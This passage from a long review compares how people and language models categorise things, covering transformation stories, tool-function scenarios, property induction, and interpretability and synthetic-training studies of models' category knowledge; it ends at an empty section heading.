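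McClelland and Thompson (2007), in *Using domain-general principles to explain children's causal reasoning abilities*, built a connectionist model of children's reasoning about blickets to try to show that it needs no mental module devoted to causes. Suppose that objects A and B together set off the detector, and then A alone does not. Four-year-olds conclude that B is a blicket, although they have never seen it on the detector by itself. McClelland and Thompson first trained a network on other objects, so that it learned which features tend to go with setting off the detector. They then froze those connections and let the network adjust only its representations of A and B, going back and forth between the two events until its predictions fitted both. Because A alone fails, its representation moves towards those of the ineffective objects, and the first event then fits only if B's representation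 resembles those of the effective ones. The network made several kinds of inference that four-year-olds make.

Blickets are an easy case for covariation, however, because no hidden factor affects both which object someone places on the machine and whether the machine lights up. The light is therefore equally likely whether one sees an object on the machine or puts it there. The earlier training also included pairs in which one effective object was enough to set off the machine, so the network already had a rule to apply to A and B.

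Covariation also has trouble explaining why people give causes more weight than their effects. People who learned about roobans gave their diet more weight than the sticky feet it caused, though the description linked the two equally in both directions. Rogers and McClelland accept that the word "cause" can have this influence, which they think people learn from language. On their view, causal knowledge consists of expectations about how sequences of events will turn out, and is the same kind of knowledge as the rest of what people know about objects.

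### Whether the dispute disappears

The value of this reply depends on how far such expectations carry over to new changes. Suppose a network learns about the forest of skunks and raccoons from painted animals as well as natural ones. It can fit both with a weighted sum:

P(skunk) = 0.1 + 0.8 × stripes − 0.4 × paint

The sum gives 10% for a plain animal, 90% for one with natural stripes, and 50% for one with painted stripes, all correct. But it has no term for an animal that someone has sprayed with skunk scent, so a network trained only on examples with paint would have to learn about scent from scratch.

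A network with wider experience could do better. Costumes, dyes, wigs and perfumes all change one feature of an animal but leave its parents, insides and later behaviour unchanged. These outcomes vary together across many episodes, so the network should learn to give such disguises similar internal patterns, for the same reason that it groups canaries with salmon. It would then make the right prediction about a new disguise that received a similar pattern. The network would have learned part of what a causal theory contains, only from covariation among interventions and their results.

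If this worked for every way of changing every relevant feature, the contrast between covariation and causal structure would mostly disappear. Richens and Everitt's theorem implies that, for almost all tasks, the causal graph of whatever affected such a network's success could be worked out from its decisions. Rogers and McClelland would still not call the network's knowledge a theory, because to them a theory is explicit, as in science. But few psychologists think that a child's theory of skunks is explicit in that way, so the disagreement is mostly about the word "theory".

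The connectionist position therefore removes the dispute over coherent categories and feature weights, since both sides can predict the same results there. The dispute over interventions remains, but the question changes from what a network's concepts are made of to whether the network generalises correctly when an unfamiliar change separates features that normally go together.

This can be tested with a change that looks like one familiar kind of change but works like another. For example, a vet might give a young raccoon an injection that only colours its fur, so that it grows up black with a white stripe. A network that compares whole episodes may group this with the injection in Keil's story and answer "skunk", while one that represents what the injection does will treat it like dye and answer "raccoon".

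## Transformation and function tests given to language models

Two groups of researchers have tested language models with the kinds of stories that psychologists used with people. Their results are the most direct evidence so far about how a model classifies things. But the models date from 2022 and 2023, and a similarity rule could have produced many of their answers.

### The psychologists' own stories

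In 2023, Zhang, She and colleagues asked in *You are what you're for* whether language alone could pass on essentialist beliefs. If a model trained only on text answers like an essentialist, it must have learned to do so from language. The researchers took stories from seven earlier publications. In some, an operation or accident changes a thing, and in others, an animal grows up among animals of another kind, like Edith, the calf raised on a pig farm. Sandra Waxman and colleagues, for instance, used such adoption stories in a 2007 study to compare children from different cultures.

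Zhang and colleagues gave each version of each story 50 times to a small GPT-3 model from OpenAI and to BLOOM, an open multilingual model trained by the BigScience project. They counted an answer as agreement if it matched what most people in the original study said.

| Original study | Type of story | GPT-3 | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rose and Nichols, 2019 | Transformation | 75% | 48% |
| Rose and Nichols, 2019 | Adoption | 69% | 48% |
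| Rose and Nichols, 2020 | Transformation | 63% | 59% |
| Rose and Nichols, 2020 | Adoption | 70% | 65% |
| Gelman and Wellman | Transformation | 37% | 75% |
| Gelman and Wellman | Adoption | 19% | 40% |
| Keil | Transformation | 49% | 42% |
| Waxman and colleagues | Adoption | 7% | 27% |
| Hampton and colleagues | Transformation | 91% | 68% |
| Barton and Komatsu | Transformation | 72% | 2% |

Zhang and colleagues noticed that GPT-3 mostly agreed with people when the story mentioned a thing's purpose or material, but it matched the children on only 37% of Gelman and Wellman's transformation stories, in which things lose their insides.

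The percentages are also hard to interpret. When a question has two possible answers, 49% agreement is about what guessing would produce. But a model that always answered "changed" would also score about half on an equal mix of Keil's stories, because its answers would match older children's about the coffeepot but not about the raccoon. Guessing cannot explain 7% agreement, so either GPT-3 usually gave the opposite answer or many of its answers were too unclear to count.

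Zhang and colleagues treat the 91% for Hampton's stories as a control result, because an animal that now looks and acts like a bee has changed almost completely. The majority answer also differed between Hampton's experiments, so a model's agreement with the majority depends on which students gave the answers.

### Purpose, material and appearance

For their own three experiments, Zhang and colleagues used a larger version of GPT-3 and wrote new stories about twelve things:

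- animals: chicken, cow, worm and bat
- other natural things: lightning, cloud, sun and soil
- artefacts: bed, microwave, lotion and keychain

The researchers asked GPT-3 ten times what each thing was for and kept its most common answer. They then gave the models stories in which scientists tried to turn one thing into another from the same group. In one story, the scientists wanted to turn a chicken into a worm. The result looked like a chicken, but tests showed that it did not produce eggs and only helped to decompose organic matter. The researchers asked the models whether it was a chicken or a worm.

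The probability that GPT-3 would name the new thing rose by 0.80 when the purpose changed and by 0.11 when the appearance changed. For BLOOM, the figures were 0.15 and 0.06. Zhang and colleagues advise caution about the BLOOM results because they had to restrict its output heavily, and most of its answers were then unclear. For GPT-3, changing the purpose had the largest effect for artefacts, a smaller effect for animals, and the smallest for natural things such as clouds.

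The second experiment tested material instead of purpose. The researchers again used GPT-3's own descriptions, for example that lightning consists of charged particles. Changing the material raised the probability of the new name by 0.46, and changing the appearance raised it by 0.26. For BLOOM, the probability changed by only 0.08 and 0.04, respectively.

The third experiment varied all three properties at once. The table shows how much more one property moved GPT-3's answers than another.

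| | Artefacts | Animals | Other natural things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose compared with material | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| Material compared with appearance | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.43 |

Purpose mattered most in every group, but only slightly more than material for natural things such as lightning. BLOOM gave purpose clearly more weight than material only for artefacts.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that language may be enough to pass on essentialist beliefs, especially beliefs about what things are for. They see the third experiment as a reply to Neufeld's objection that a thing's purpose is only a clue to its insides. The stories in that experiment state both the purpose and the material, so a reader need not infer one from the other. This is a reasonable reply if a thing's essence is its material. But someone who thinks a chicken's essence is whatever makes it grow and behave like a chicken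 can still take its egg-laying as a sign of that hidden cause.

The researchers did not give the new stories to people, so the experiments show which factors changed GPT-3's answers but not whether those factors would change people's answers by similar amounts.

### Explaining the answers by association

A similarity rule can explain the effect of purpose without any belief about essences. In text, "produces eggs" often appears with "chicken", and "decomposes organic matter" with "worm". The researchers also got each purpose by asking GPT-3, so they had in effect chosen phrases the model already linked to each thing.

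Zhang and colleagues point out that the sentence about appearance contains the word "chicken", which ought to be an even stronger association. But the story gives one statement about appearance and two about purpose, that the thing doesn't do what chickens do and that it does what worms do. If "looked like a chicken" favours "chicken" by 50 to 1, and each statement about purpose favours "worm" by 20 to 1, then multiplying the odds favours "worm" by 20 × 20 ÷ 50, or 8 to 1. The phrase "looked like" is a further hint that the thing isn't a chicken, because people often say that something "looked like" a chicken when it turned out to be something else.

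GPT-3 had to do more than count words. A simple count would treat "didn't produce eggs" as evidence for a chicken, because it contains "eggs". The model must have processed the "didn't", but a similarity account can explain that too, since lacking a typical feature makes a thing less similar to a chicken.

The differences between groups also fit a similarity rule. In the second experiment, a change of material mattered least for animals, with an effect 0.23 smaller than for natural things such as lightning. A chicken and a cow consist of much the same substances, so material distinguishes them poorly, whereas lightning and soil have almost nothing in common. On the usual view of essentialism, hidden material defines natural kinds but not artefacts, so material should have mattered least for artefacts.

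Zhang and colleagues consider whether GPT-3 merely used whichever property best distinguished the two things. They answer that transformation tests are the classic evidence of essentialist thinking, so a model that still classifies a thing as the same kind after such changes must be categorising by essence. This assumes that the tests measure the same thing in a model as in a person, which is the point in dispute.

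Rose, Zhang and colleagues, in *Teleology and generics*, examined the same possibility in people. They had 50 people sort 40 properties into behaviour, biology, purpose and social life, and kept the four clearest examples of each. They used these to invent four creatures, Vulpans, Zerps, Jigs and Xans, each with one property of each type. Another 100 people read that toxic waste had replaced one of a creature's properties with a second creature's property of the same type, then rated from 1 to 7 which kind the changed creature now belonged to.

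Changing a creature's purpose moved people's ratings further towards the second creature than changing any other property did. For example, it moved the ratings 0.4 to 0.6 points more than changing its biology did. Most ratings stayed below the middle of the scale, as one would expect when three of the four properties remain the same.

Rose and colleagues tested whether the purposes simply pointed more clearly to particular animals by giving three older language models the unfinished sentence "An animal that [property] is a ...". If a model predicts the next word with high confidence, the property is a strong clue to some familiar animal. Purposes were no stronger clues than the other types of property. The two exceptions were "making honey", which suggested a bee, and "swimming", which suggested a fish, but neither affected people's ratings more than other properties of its type did.

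This is good evidence that people's answers did not depend on links to familiar animals. It helps less with interpreting GPT-3's answers, because Zhang and colleagues used familiar things and phrases that GPT-3 had supplied. A similarity rule that gives extra weight to purposes could also produce the ratings of the invented creatures. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that if purposes were essences, they would be good clues to a thing's kind. So even a stronger link between purposes and kinds would not have shown which explanation was right.

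### Mops, pencils and whistles

A test of how people understand tools gives a similarity rule less to work with. In 2004, the psychologists Sergio Chaigneau, Lawrence Barsalou and Steven Sloman proposed HIPE theory, named after an object's history, people's intentions, physical structure and the events in which someone uses the object. According to the theory, people understand a tool through a causal graph:

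history → structure → outcome ← action ← goal

Someone who designs an object to wipe up water will probably give it an absorbent end, and someone who wants to wipe up water will probably press that end against the spill. The structure and the action then produce the outcome. They are the near causes, and history and goal are distant ones. The graph implies that the near causes screen off the distant ones, meaning that once we know the near causes, the distant ones tell us nothing more about the outcome:

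P(outcome | structure, action, history, goal) = P(outcome | structure, action)

Suppose that 90% of objects made for wiping have an absorbent end, compared with 20% of objects formed by accident. When pressed against a spill, an absorbent end works 95% of the time and any other end works 5% of the time. Someone who knows only that an object was made for wiping should expect it to work with probability 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86. For an object formed by accident, the probability is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.23. Someone who knows that the end is absorbent should expect it to work 95% of the time, whether the object was made for wiping or formed by accident.

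Chaigneau and colleagues wrote scenarios about a makeshift mop, pencil and whistle. In the normal version of the mop story, Jane wants to wipe up some water and makes an object from a bundle of thick cloth and a stick. Later, John wants to wipe up a spill, finds the object and presses the cloth against the water. Each of four other versions changed one part:

- History: the cloth and stick became attached by accident while Jane was cleaning the attic.
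- Goal: John was looking for food and picked up the object without thinking.
- Structure: the bundle consisted of plastic bags.
- Action: John held the object upside down and pressed the bare wood against the water.

People rated whether John had probably wiped up the spill, whether the scenario illustrated the function of a mop, and whether it was appropriate to call the object a mop.

In *Testing Causal Models of Word Meaning in GPT-3 and -4*, Musker and Pavlick (2023) gave the same scenarios to OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4. A later version, *Testing Causal Models of Word Meaning in LLMs* (Musker and Pavlick, 2024), added Falcon-40B, an open model from the Technology Innovation Institute. The table shows how much each change lowered the outcome's rating on a scale from 1 to 7, averaged over the three objects.

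| | History | Goal | Structure | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.4 | 0.8 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| GPT-3 | 4.0 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 4.7 |
| Falcon-40B | −0.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.6 |

GPT-4's answers were very close to people's ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.92 across all three questions, and 0.88 when the model could answer only yes or no. GPT-4 and people also departed from the theory's predictions in the same way. When asked whether to call the object a mop, both lowered their ratings much more for the wrong structure than for the wrong action, which makes sense because an object is still a mop when someone holds it upside down.

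GPT-3 did worse. On all three questions, an accidental history lowered its 1-to-7 ratings more than a faulty structure did. When Musker and Pavlick asked it directly, GPT-3 correctly answered that a mop made of unabsorbent material would not work, but it did not give that fact the right weight when rating a story.

For each of the three questions, the theory predicts that structure matters more than history and that action matters more than goal, making six predictions in all. GPT-3 matched three of them with the rating scale, which it seemed to use poorly. With yes-or-no answers, it matched four when the researchers used the probability of "yes" and five when they counted its repeated answers. A model that guessed would match at least four about a third of the time and at least five about one time in nine. Presenting the scenarios in five other ways made GPT-3's answers less like people's.

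Falcon-40B matched all six predictions with both types of answer, but failed a further experiment in which the scenarios changed the history, the goal or both. People gave lower ratings when either one changed, and the lowest when both did. GPT-4 and GPT-3 did the same, while Falcon's ratings hardly changed. But a model that lowered its rating for every unusual detail would also pass this experiment, so GPT-3's success is weak evidence that it used the causal graph.

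With only three objects, one badly written story can also have a large effect on the averages. One of the objects was a whistle made from a shell with its tip broken off. In the version with the wrong action, a man whispers his dog's name into the shell instead of blowing into it. GPT-3 answered that the dog would probably come. This is a sensible answer, but it lowered GPT-3's score. When Musker and Pavlick changed the name to a random word, GPT-3 said that the dog would not come.

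### What GPT-4's answers could mean

Word association could explain GPT-4's answers about the plastic bags, since "plastic bags" may be a less likely phrase than "thick cloth" in a passage about wiping up water. It does not easily explain the answers about the upside-down mop, because the story with the wrong action still mentions thick cloth, a stick, a spill and someone who wants to wipe it up. GPT-4 lowered its rating of that story by 3.7 points, so it must have taken account of which end touched the water.

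However, the model may not have used the graph that HIPE theory describes. A rule with fixed weights, large for structure and action and small for history and goal, would produce almost the same ratings. To tell the two explanations apart, an experimenter could leave the structure out of the story. If the model uses the causal graph, history should then strongly affect its ratings, because history is the best available clue to the structure. In the earlier example, learning that the object came together by accident lowers the chance of success from 86% to 23% if the structure is unknown, but has no effect if the structure is known. With a fixed weight, history would have the same small effect in both cases. Musker and Pavlick described the structure in every story, so they did not test this.

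GPT-4 may also have been reciting text from its training data. The mop, pencil and whistle scenarios came from a 2004 article, which may have been in that data along with later discussions of its results. GPT-3 may have been trained on the article too and still did worse, but a larger model can memorise more of its training text. Zhang and colleagues' new stories avoid this problem but not that of association.

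Musker and Pavlick hesitate to conclude that GPT-4 reasons as people do. They suggest that psychologists may have expected too much of the test. Psychologists generally assume that people pass it because their concepts come from acting in a physical world. If a model that has learned mostly from text can also pass, passing does not prove that a learner has had such experience. This is still compatible with concepts having causal structure, since a learner could acquire the causal graph of a mop from descriptions.

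### Newer models

GPT-3's failures are weak evidence about current models, and GPT-4's success is weak evidence about how a model with a different design and training reaches its answers. No one seems to have published a repeat of either study on a model from 2025 or 2026. There also seems to be no test of whether models show the causal status effect (the tendency to give a cause more weight than its effects) or rate invented animals as Rehder's students did.

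Recent research on categories in models has mostly examined other effects. *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models* (2025) found that models, like people, usually name objects in images at a middle level of description, such as "dog" instead of "animal" or "poodle". As with typicality, a model could do this with or without causal beliefs.

The closest recent work is *LECAT* (Mun, Sap and Elazar, 2026), which tested whether models' predictions reflect when a typical feature should be absent. For example, aeroplanes are fast, and so are red aeroplanes, but aeroplanes with broken engines are not. *LECAT* measured how likely a model was to produce "fast" after each description, compared with the model's most likely word. The test covered 199 pairs of a category and a feature, and used ten sizes of the older model Pythia and two sizes of OLMo 3, from 2025.

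An irrelevant detail such as "red" affected the larger models less than the smaller ones. But a detail that should weaken the feature, such as a broken engine, lowered the feature's score more than an irrelevant detail did in only 45% to 58% of pairs, where chance is 50%. A helpful detail, such as a strong engine, raised the score above the plain category's in 82% of pairs for the smallest Pythia model but in only about half for the largest models. Mun and colleagues suspect that larger models memorise the general statement more firmly.

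Engines make aeroplanes fast, so a broken engine should make an aeroplane slow. These results therefore suggest that causal knowledge had little effect on the models' predictions. But the researchers measured next-word predictions, using models without the further training that prepares an assistant to answer questions. A model might represent the aeroplane as slow without this affecting the predictions they measured.

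Mun and colleagues also trained small models from scratch on children's stories that mentioned two invented groups, fast "pezzdens" and poor "valins", so they could control everything each model read about the groups. Models trained on a mixture of plain statements, examples, exceptions and conditions used the features more flexibly than models trained on plain statements alone. The models trained on the mixture usually favoured the feature less after a weakening detail than after an irrelevant one, but so did those trained only on plain statements. Both could have learned this from how words such as "broken" appear in other sentences, without learning what makes a pezzden fast.

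### A test with invented kinds

A better test of current models would use invented kinds in the stories themselves and change only which feature causes which. The following item is an example:

> Tovens and marrups are two kinds of beetle. Tovens have blue shells and sour blood. Marrups have grey shells and sweet blood. In both kinds, sour blood makes the shell blue, and sweet blood makes the shell grey. Changing the shell does not affect the blood. A biologist catches a toven and permanently turns its shell grey. A month later, is it a toven or a marrup?

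In a second version, the causes run the other way. A blue shell makes the blood sour, a grey shell makes the blood sweet, and changing the blood does not affect the shell. Each version also has a story in which the biologist permanently turns the blood sweet instead of turning the shell grey. If a model gives more weight to causes than to their effects, it should tend to answer as follows:

| | Biologist turns the shell grey | Biologist turns the blood sweet |
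|---|---|---|
| Blood affects shell | Toven | Marrup |
| Shell affects blood | Marrup | Toven |

A rule that compares only the stated features gives the same answer to both stories in a column, whatever its weights. A simple score can therefore separate the two accounts:

causal effect = share of "marrup" answers when the cause changed − share of "marrup" answers when the effect changed

Each share is an average over both versions. Suppose a model gives blood more weight than colour because of what it learned about real animals. It answers "marrup" 90% of the time when the blood changes and 30% of the time when the shell changes, regardless of which is the cause. Both averages are then 60%, so its score is 0. A model whose answers always follow the cause scores 1.

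The associations between words also need to match. One standard measure of how strongly two words go together, which Mun and colleagues use for categories and their features, is pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(x, y) = log( P(x and y) ÷ (P(x) × P(y)) )

PMI is zero when two words appear together as often as chance predicts. If "chicken" appears in 1% of documents, "eggs" in 2% and both in 0.5%, they appear together 25 times as often as chance predicts, and the PMI is about 3.2. "Toven" has no such association with "blue" or "sour". But a feature could still suggest a familiar animal, so researchers should try each feature in the unfinished sentence that Rose and colleagues used and discard any with an obvious completion. They should also swap the names and features, so that marrups have the blue shells and sour blood in half the items.

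A model might also favour whichever feature the causal sentence mentions first, so half the items should put the effect first, as in "the shell is blue because the blood is sour".

A usable test would need dozens of such items, with different mechanisms, so that one poor story could not distort the result. People would need to answer the same items, because nobody knows how much they would rely on the cause in this case. Some may think that neither operation can turn one beetle into another. Researchers would also need to write new items for each test, because once a story about tovens is published, a model could reproduce the answer from its training data.

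The same design could test the role of purpose. One version of the story would add that the blood attracts mates, and another that the shell does. When the feature that attracts mates is the effect rather than the cause, someone who judges by purpose should give a different answer from someone who judges by causes. Some versions should explain how the feature attracts mates and others should not, because *The Role of Function in Categories* reports that function matters less to people's classifications when they do not understand the system behind it.

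A model could still score well by learning that the feature named before "makes" determines the animal's kind. A harder version would replace every causal statement with the results of two earlier experiments. For example, the prompt could say that when a keeper dyed one toven's shell grey, its blood stayed sour, but when she sweetened another's blood, its shell turned grey. The model would then have to work out which feature causes the other before it could use that to judge the animal's kind.

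## Which new properties models carry from one kind to another

In experiments on property induction, people judge how far a new property extends to other kinds, rather than which kind a changed thing belongs to, as they do in a transformation test. People who hear that robins have sesamoid bones, for example, expect sparrows to have them too but are much less sure about whales. Most people know nothing about sesamoid bones, so they have to rely on what they know about the animals.

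Osherson, Wilkie and colleagues (1990), in *Category-based induction*, explained such judgements with two quantities. One is how similar the animal in question is to the animals known to have the property. The other, coverage, is how well the known animals represent the smallest category that includes every animal mentioned. To calculate it, one takes each member of that category, finds its similarity to the nearest known animal, and averages the results. The strength of the inference is a weighted sum:

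strength = α × similarity + (1 − α) × coverage

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5 and some made-up similarities, the account gives these strengths:

| Known to have the property | In question | Similarity | Coverage | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robins | Sparrows | 0.9 | 0.7 (of birds) | 0.8 |
| Robins | Whales | 0.1 | 0.3 (of animals) | 0.2 |
| Flies | Bees | 0.8 | 0.6 (of insects) | 0.7 |
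| Flies and orangutans | Bees | 0.8 | 0.4 (of animals) | 0.6 |

In the last row, adding another animal that has the property weakens the inference. People often judge this way too, as if they had reasoned that the property can't be special to insects. But the formula gives the same result from similarities and a list of categories, without a theory about the property. Osherson and colleagues used it to account for thirteen such effects, so none of the thirteen can show that people reason about causes.

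### Diseases and genes

Similarity explains people's inferences less well when they know how a property spreads. Kemp and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Structured Statistical Models of Inductive Reasoning*, give the example of a property found in bears. Moose seem more likely than salmon to share it if it is sesamoid bones, but salmon may seem more likely if it is a disease, because bears could have caught it from salmon they ate.

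In the first experiment of *Inductive reasoning about causally transmitted properties*, Shafto, Kemp and colleagues asked 14 people about food chains, such as carrots, rabbits and foxes. The participants rated from 1 to 7 how likely one species was to carry the same bacteria or have the same enzyme as another.

| | Bacteria | Enzyme |
|---|---|---|
| From a species to one that eats it | 5.09 | 3.16 |
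| From a species to one that it eats | 4.42 | 3.24 |
| Between close relatives, such as two mammals | 4.37 | 5.43 |
| Between more distant ones, such as a mammal and a bird | 4.11 | 3.68 |

The ratings for enzymes depended on how closely the species were related, and it made no difference which species ate the other. The ratings for bacteria did depend on which species ate the other, and hardly at all on how closely they were related.

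Shafto and colleagues explain the ratings for diseases with a simple causal model. Each species has a probability b of catching the disease from an outside source, and each infected species passes it to a given predator with probability t. The values that best fitted people's answers were b = 0.1 and t = 0.5. If the prey is ill, the predator stays healthy only if it catches the disease neither from the prey nor from an outside source, so it is ill with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. The overall chance that the predator is ill is 0.1 × 0.55 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.145. The chance that the prey is ill, given that the predator is, is therefore 0.055 ÷ 0.145, or 38%. The inference from predator to prey is weaker because the predator may have caught the disease elsewhere.

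For genes, they used a model in which a property starts at the root of a family tree and occasionally switches on or off along the branches, so close relatives tend to share it. They compared both models with the ratings of 42 people who had learned about two food webs of seven species each. Half judged a disease and half a gene. The table gives each model's correlation with the ratings for the two food webs.

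| | Disease | Gene |
|---|---|---|
| Food web model | 0.84 and 0.81 | 0.33 and −0.10 |
| Family tree model | 0.27 and 0.12 | 0.91 and 0.90 |

The formula of Osherson and colleagues, which uses a more flexible kind of similarity, can explain a difference between the two directions in the disease ratings, but not why people showed that difference only for bacteria. It predicts that people will extend a property from mice to bats more readily than from bats to mice, because mice cover the mammals better, and it predicts the same difference for enzymes as for bacteria.

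A similarity theorist could also say that the word "disease" makes people compare animals by their place in the food web. Kemp and Tenenbaum tested a model that compares animals this way but ignores who eats whom. Its correlations with the disease ratings were 0.69 and 0.74, compared with 0.83 and 0.80 for a model that included that information. Closeness in the food web therefore explains much of the pattern, and who eats whom explains a smaller part that similarity can't.

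In another experiment by Shafto and colleagues, twenty people studied cards with facts about unnamed animals, such as "Animal A is eaten by animal D", then judged how a disease would spread. They made much stronger inferences from prey to predator than the reverse. They knew nothing else about these animals, so they must have combined the facts on the cards with a general belief about how diseases spread.

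### A property that means nothing

Researchers who test language models on property induction have mostly used properties without any content, so these tests cannot compare diseases with genes. Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2021), in *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?*, measured the probability that models such as GPT-2 and BERT assigned to a sentence like "All birds can dax" after "Robins can dax". The probability was higher when the first sentence named a typical bird, but only modestly. Much of the variation in scores was unrelated to birds. A model that has just read "can dax" tends to repeat it about any category, so the researchers had to subtract this tendency.

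Han, Ransom and colleagues (2023), in *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models*, gave 792 pairs of arguments to people and to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and asked which argument in each pair was stronger. Each argument concerned an unspecified "property P". For example, one might extend the property from dogs to all mammals and the other from hedgehogs to all mammals. The pairs involved mammals, birds and vehicles, and covered eleven of the effects that Osherson and colleagues had described.

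GPT-3.5 did poorly and often chose based on which argument came first. GPT-4 agreed with people about similarity and typicality in all three domains. It failed most clearly on cases like the flies and orangutans. People mostly preferred the argument without the orangutans, while GPT-4 strongly preferred the one with them, often explaining that an extra example makes a conclusion more secure.

In this failure, GPT-4 seems to have applied a general rule about evidence where it did not fit. The failure does not suggest that GPT-4 relied on similarity, because the similarity account predicts people's choice. GPT-4's successes do not show that it used anything more than similarity, because the same account predicts all eleven effects. Han and colleagues also used the similarity account's formula to select most of the pairs.

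### Membership and similarity in the same activations

A model could extend a property from birds to robins because robins are birds or because robins are similar to birds. In *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024) tried to distinguish these two explanations in four models: Google's Gemma 2 (2 billion and 9 billion parameters), Meta's Llama 3 8B, and Mistral 7B. They asked, for example, whether robins are "daxable", given that birds are.

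The questions covered 44 categories. Half were about a member of the category, a quarter about a similar non-member, and a quarter about a dissimilar non-member. One measure of similarity was based on which of three objects people pick as the odd one out. By this measure, a bee is more similar to birds (0.92) than a penguin is (0.82), so a model that used only this similarity would extend a property of birds to bees before penguins. A second measure was based on how words are used in text.

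The right answer was "yes" for members of a category and "no" for outsiders, and the models gave it for 79% to 90% of questions. On average, they favoured "yes" even for members that were unlike the rest of their category. The probability of "yes" also tended to be higher when the two things were more similar, with a correlation of 0.59 to 0.68 for similarity based on people's choices and 0.26 to 0.42 for similarity based on text. People show a similar effect. The psychologist Steven Sloman found that they extend a property from birds to robins more readily than to penguins, although they agree that both are birds.

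To find out how the models reach these answers, Rodriguez and colleagues used distributed alignment search. This method tests whether some part of a network's activations plays the role of a step in a proposed explanation. Here, the proposed step is deciding whether the second thing is a kind of the first. The method works as follows:

1. Choose two questions with different answers to this step. The base question might ask about birds and orchids, and the source question about birds and robins.
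2. Run the model on both questions and record its activations at the same layer and word position.
3. Rotate the activations, which means describing the same point with a new set of axes.
4. Replace the base question's values on some of the new axes with the source question's values, and leave the others alone.
5. Rotate back and let the model finish answering the base question.

If the chosen axes encode the decision about membership, the model should now answer "yes" about orchids. A training procedure adjusts the rotation and the number of axes to replace so that this happens as often as possible. The researchers then test the result on new questions and measure interchange intervention accuracy, the share of tests in which the model's answer matches what the explanation predicts.

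The rotation is needed because a network may spread one piece of information over many units. Suppose two units have the values (3, 1) for the base question and (4, 6) for the source, and the model stores membership in the second value minus the first. This difference is −2 for the base and 2 for the source. The sum of the values, which is 4 for the base and 10 for the source, stores something else. Copying the source's second value into the base gives (3, 6), which changes the sum as well as the difference. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees makes the sum and the difference separate coordinates, apart from a constant factor. Replacing only the difference then gives (1, 3), which has the source's difference and the base's sum.

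A flexible training procedure might force almost any explanation to fit. To test for this, Rodriguez and colleagues trained the method to make the models answer with the irrelevant words "chart" and "view". The method always scored lower with these than with the real answers, "yes" and "no". With the real answers, it scored 80% to 90% at the best positions, which were around the last part of the second noun in the middle layers.

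Rodriguez and colleagues then tested the same axes only on dissimilar members and similar outsiders, the cases where membership and similarity conflict. The scores fell by 17 or 18 percentage points in every model when similarity was based on people's choices, and by 3 to 5 points when it was based on text. They conclude that the models' activations entangle membership with similarity.

Part of this drop may only repeat what the models' answers had already shown. If a model wrongly thinks that a bee counts as a bird, copying its activations will carry the wrong answer into the other question. The result would also fit a model that makes a single graded judgement of how far a bee is a bird, and has no separate records of membership and similarity to confuse. In either case, these axes carry a judgement about kinds, which need not include any belief about causes.

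### A tree learned from invented facts

Models are trained on so much text about real animals that nobody can tell which facts they are combining and which they are recalling. In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by inventing eight things with names such as "bisder" and "ruper". They arranged them in a tree with three levels of category. The members of each category shared two properties, also described in invented words. Pairs in the same lowest-level category therefore shared six properties, pairs whose smallest common category was one level higher shared four, and all other pairs shared two.

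The researchers wrote these facts as ordinary sentences that never mentioned a category, and mixed them into the training of Pythia and OLMo 2, two families of open models. The models ranged from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The new sentences made up about 2% to 4% of the text during 5,000 training steps, and the rest was the models' usual training data.

Another property, "chubbles bragely", belonged to bisder. The training text did not include whether ruper, the other member of the smallest category, had it. Each of the six things outside that category also had its own property. A model that had learned the categories should extend bisder's property to ruper more readily than it extends the other six properties to ruper.

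Sobotka and colleagues call this difference the induction advantage. For one way of phrasing the sentence, it is:

induction advantage = log P(partner's property | target) − average of log P(outsider's property | target)

The result is averaged over twelve phrasings. Suppose that for one phrasing, a model gives a probability of 0.02 that ruper has bisder's property, 0.01 for each of three outsiders' properties, and 0.0025 for each of the other three. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −3.91, −4.61 and −5.99, and the outsiders' average is −5.30. The induction advantage is −3.91 + 5.30 = 1.39. Since e^1.39 is about 4, the model assigns the partner's property about four times the probability of a typical outsider's.

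In the experiment, the models gave the highest probability to facts they had read, a lower probability to the partner's property, and the lowest to the outsiders' properties. When the researchers left out the shared properties, the models gave the partner's and outsiders' properties equal probability. The models must therefore have used the shared properties to work out which things belonged together.

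The tree was also present in the activations. Sobotka and colleagues paired the things whose activations were most similar, then joined the pairs into fours. This reproduced the tree exactly in OLMo 2 1B and almost exactly in a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, as Saxe and colleagues had predicted mathematically for much simpler networks. Neither model's activations gave the tree before training on the new facts. The procedure always produces a tree of this shape, so the activations determined only where each thing went, but there are 315 ways to place eight things in such a tree.

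The evidence of such a tree is weaker for real animals. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) grouped 26 animals by which internal features influenced Gemma 2 2B's answers about their classification. The groups matched biological classes such as mammals well but had notable mistakes at the finer levels of order and family. The model also made mistakes when asked for these classifications directly.

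Sobotka and colleagues found that models with more previous training on ordinary text generalised more strongly along the tree. Larger models generalised less when all sizes read the same new facts. The researchers suggest that a large model can memorise each fact so quickly that it gains little from grouping them. In support of this, larger Pythia models did memorise faster. The finding about size also resembles the results of *LECAT*, where details that should have changed a general statement had less effect on larger models. But developers normally give larger models more data, and the sizes in this experiment also differed in how fast each training step changed the model. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether the largest current models generalise less than smaller ones.

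Prompts easily overrode the learned categories. In one test, the researchers trained 1-billion-parameter models on the shared properties alone and introduced the remaining properties only in the prompt. The models extended a new property to the partner first. When the prompt instead contained repeated facts that implied a different grouping, the models came to use that grouping. So training does not limit a model to a single set of similarities, and it could in principle group animals by ancestry for one question and by diet for another.

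### What a tree leaves out

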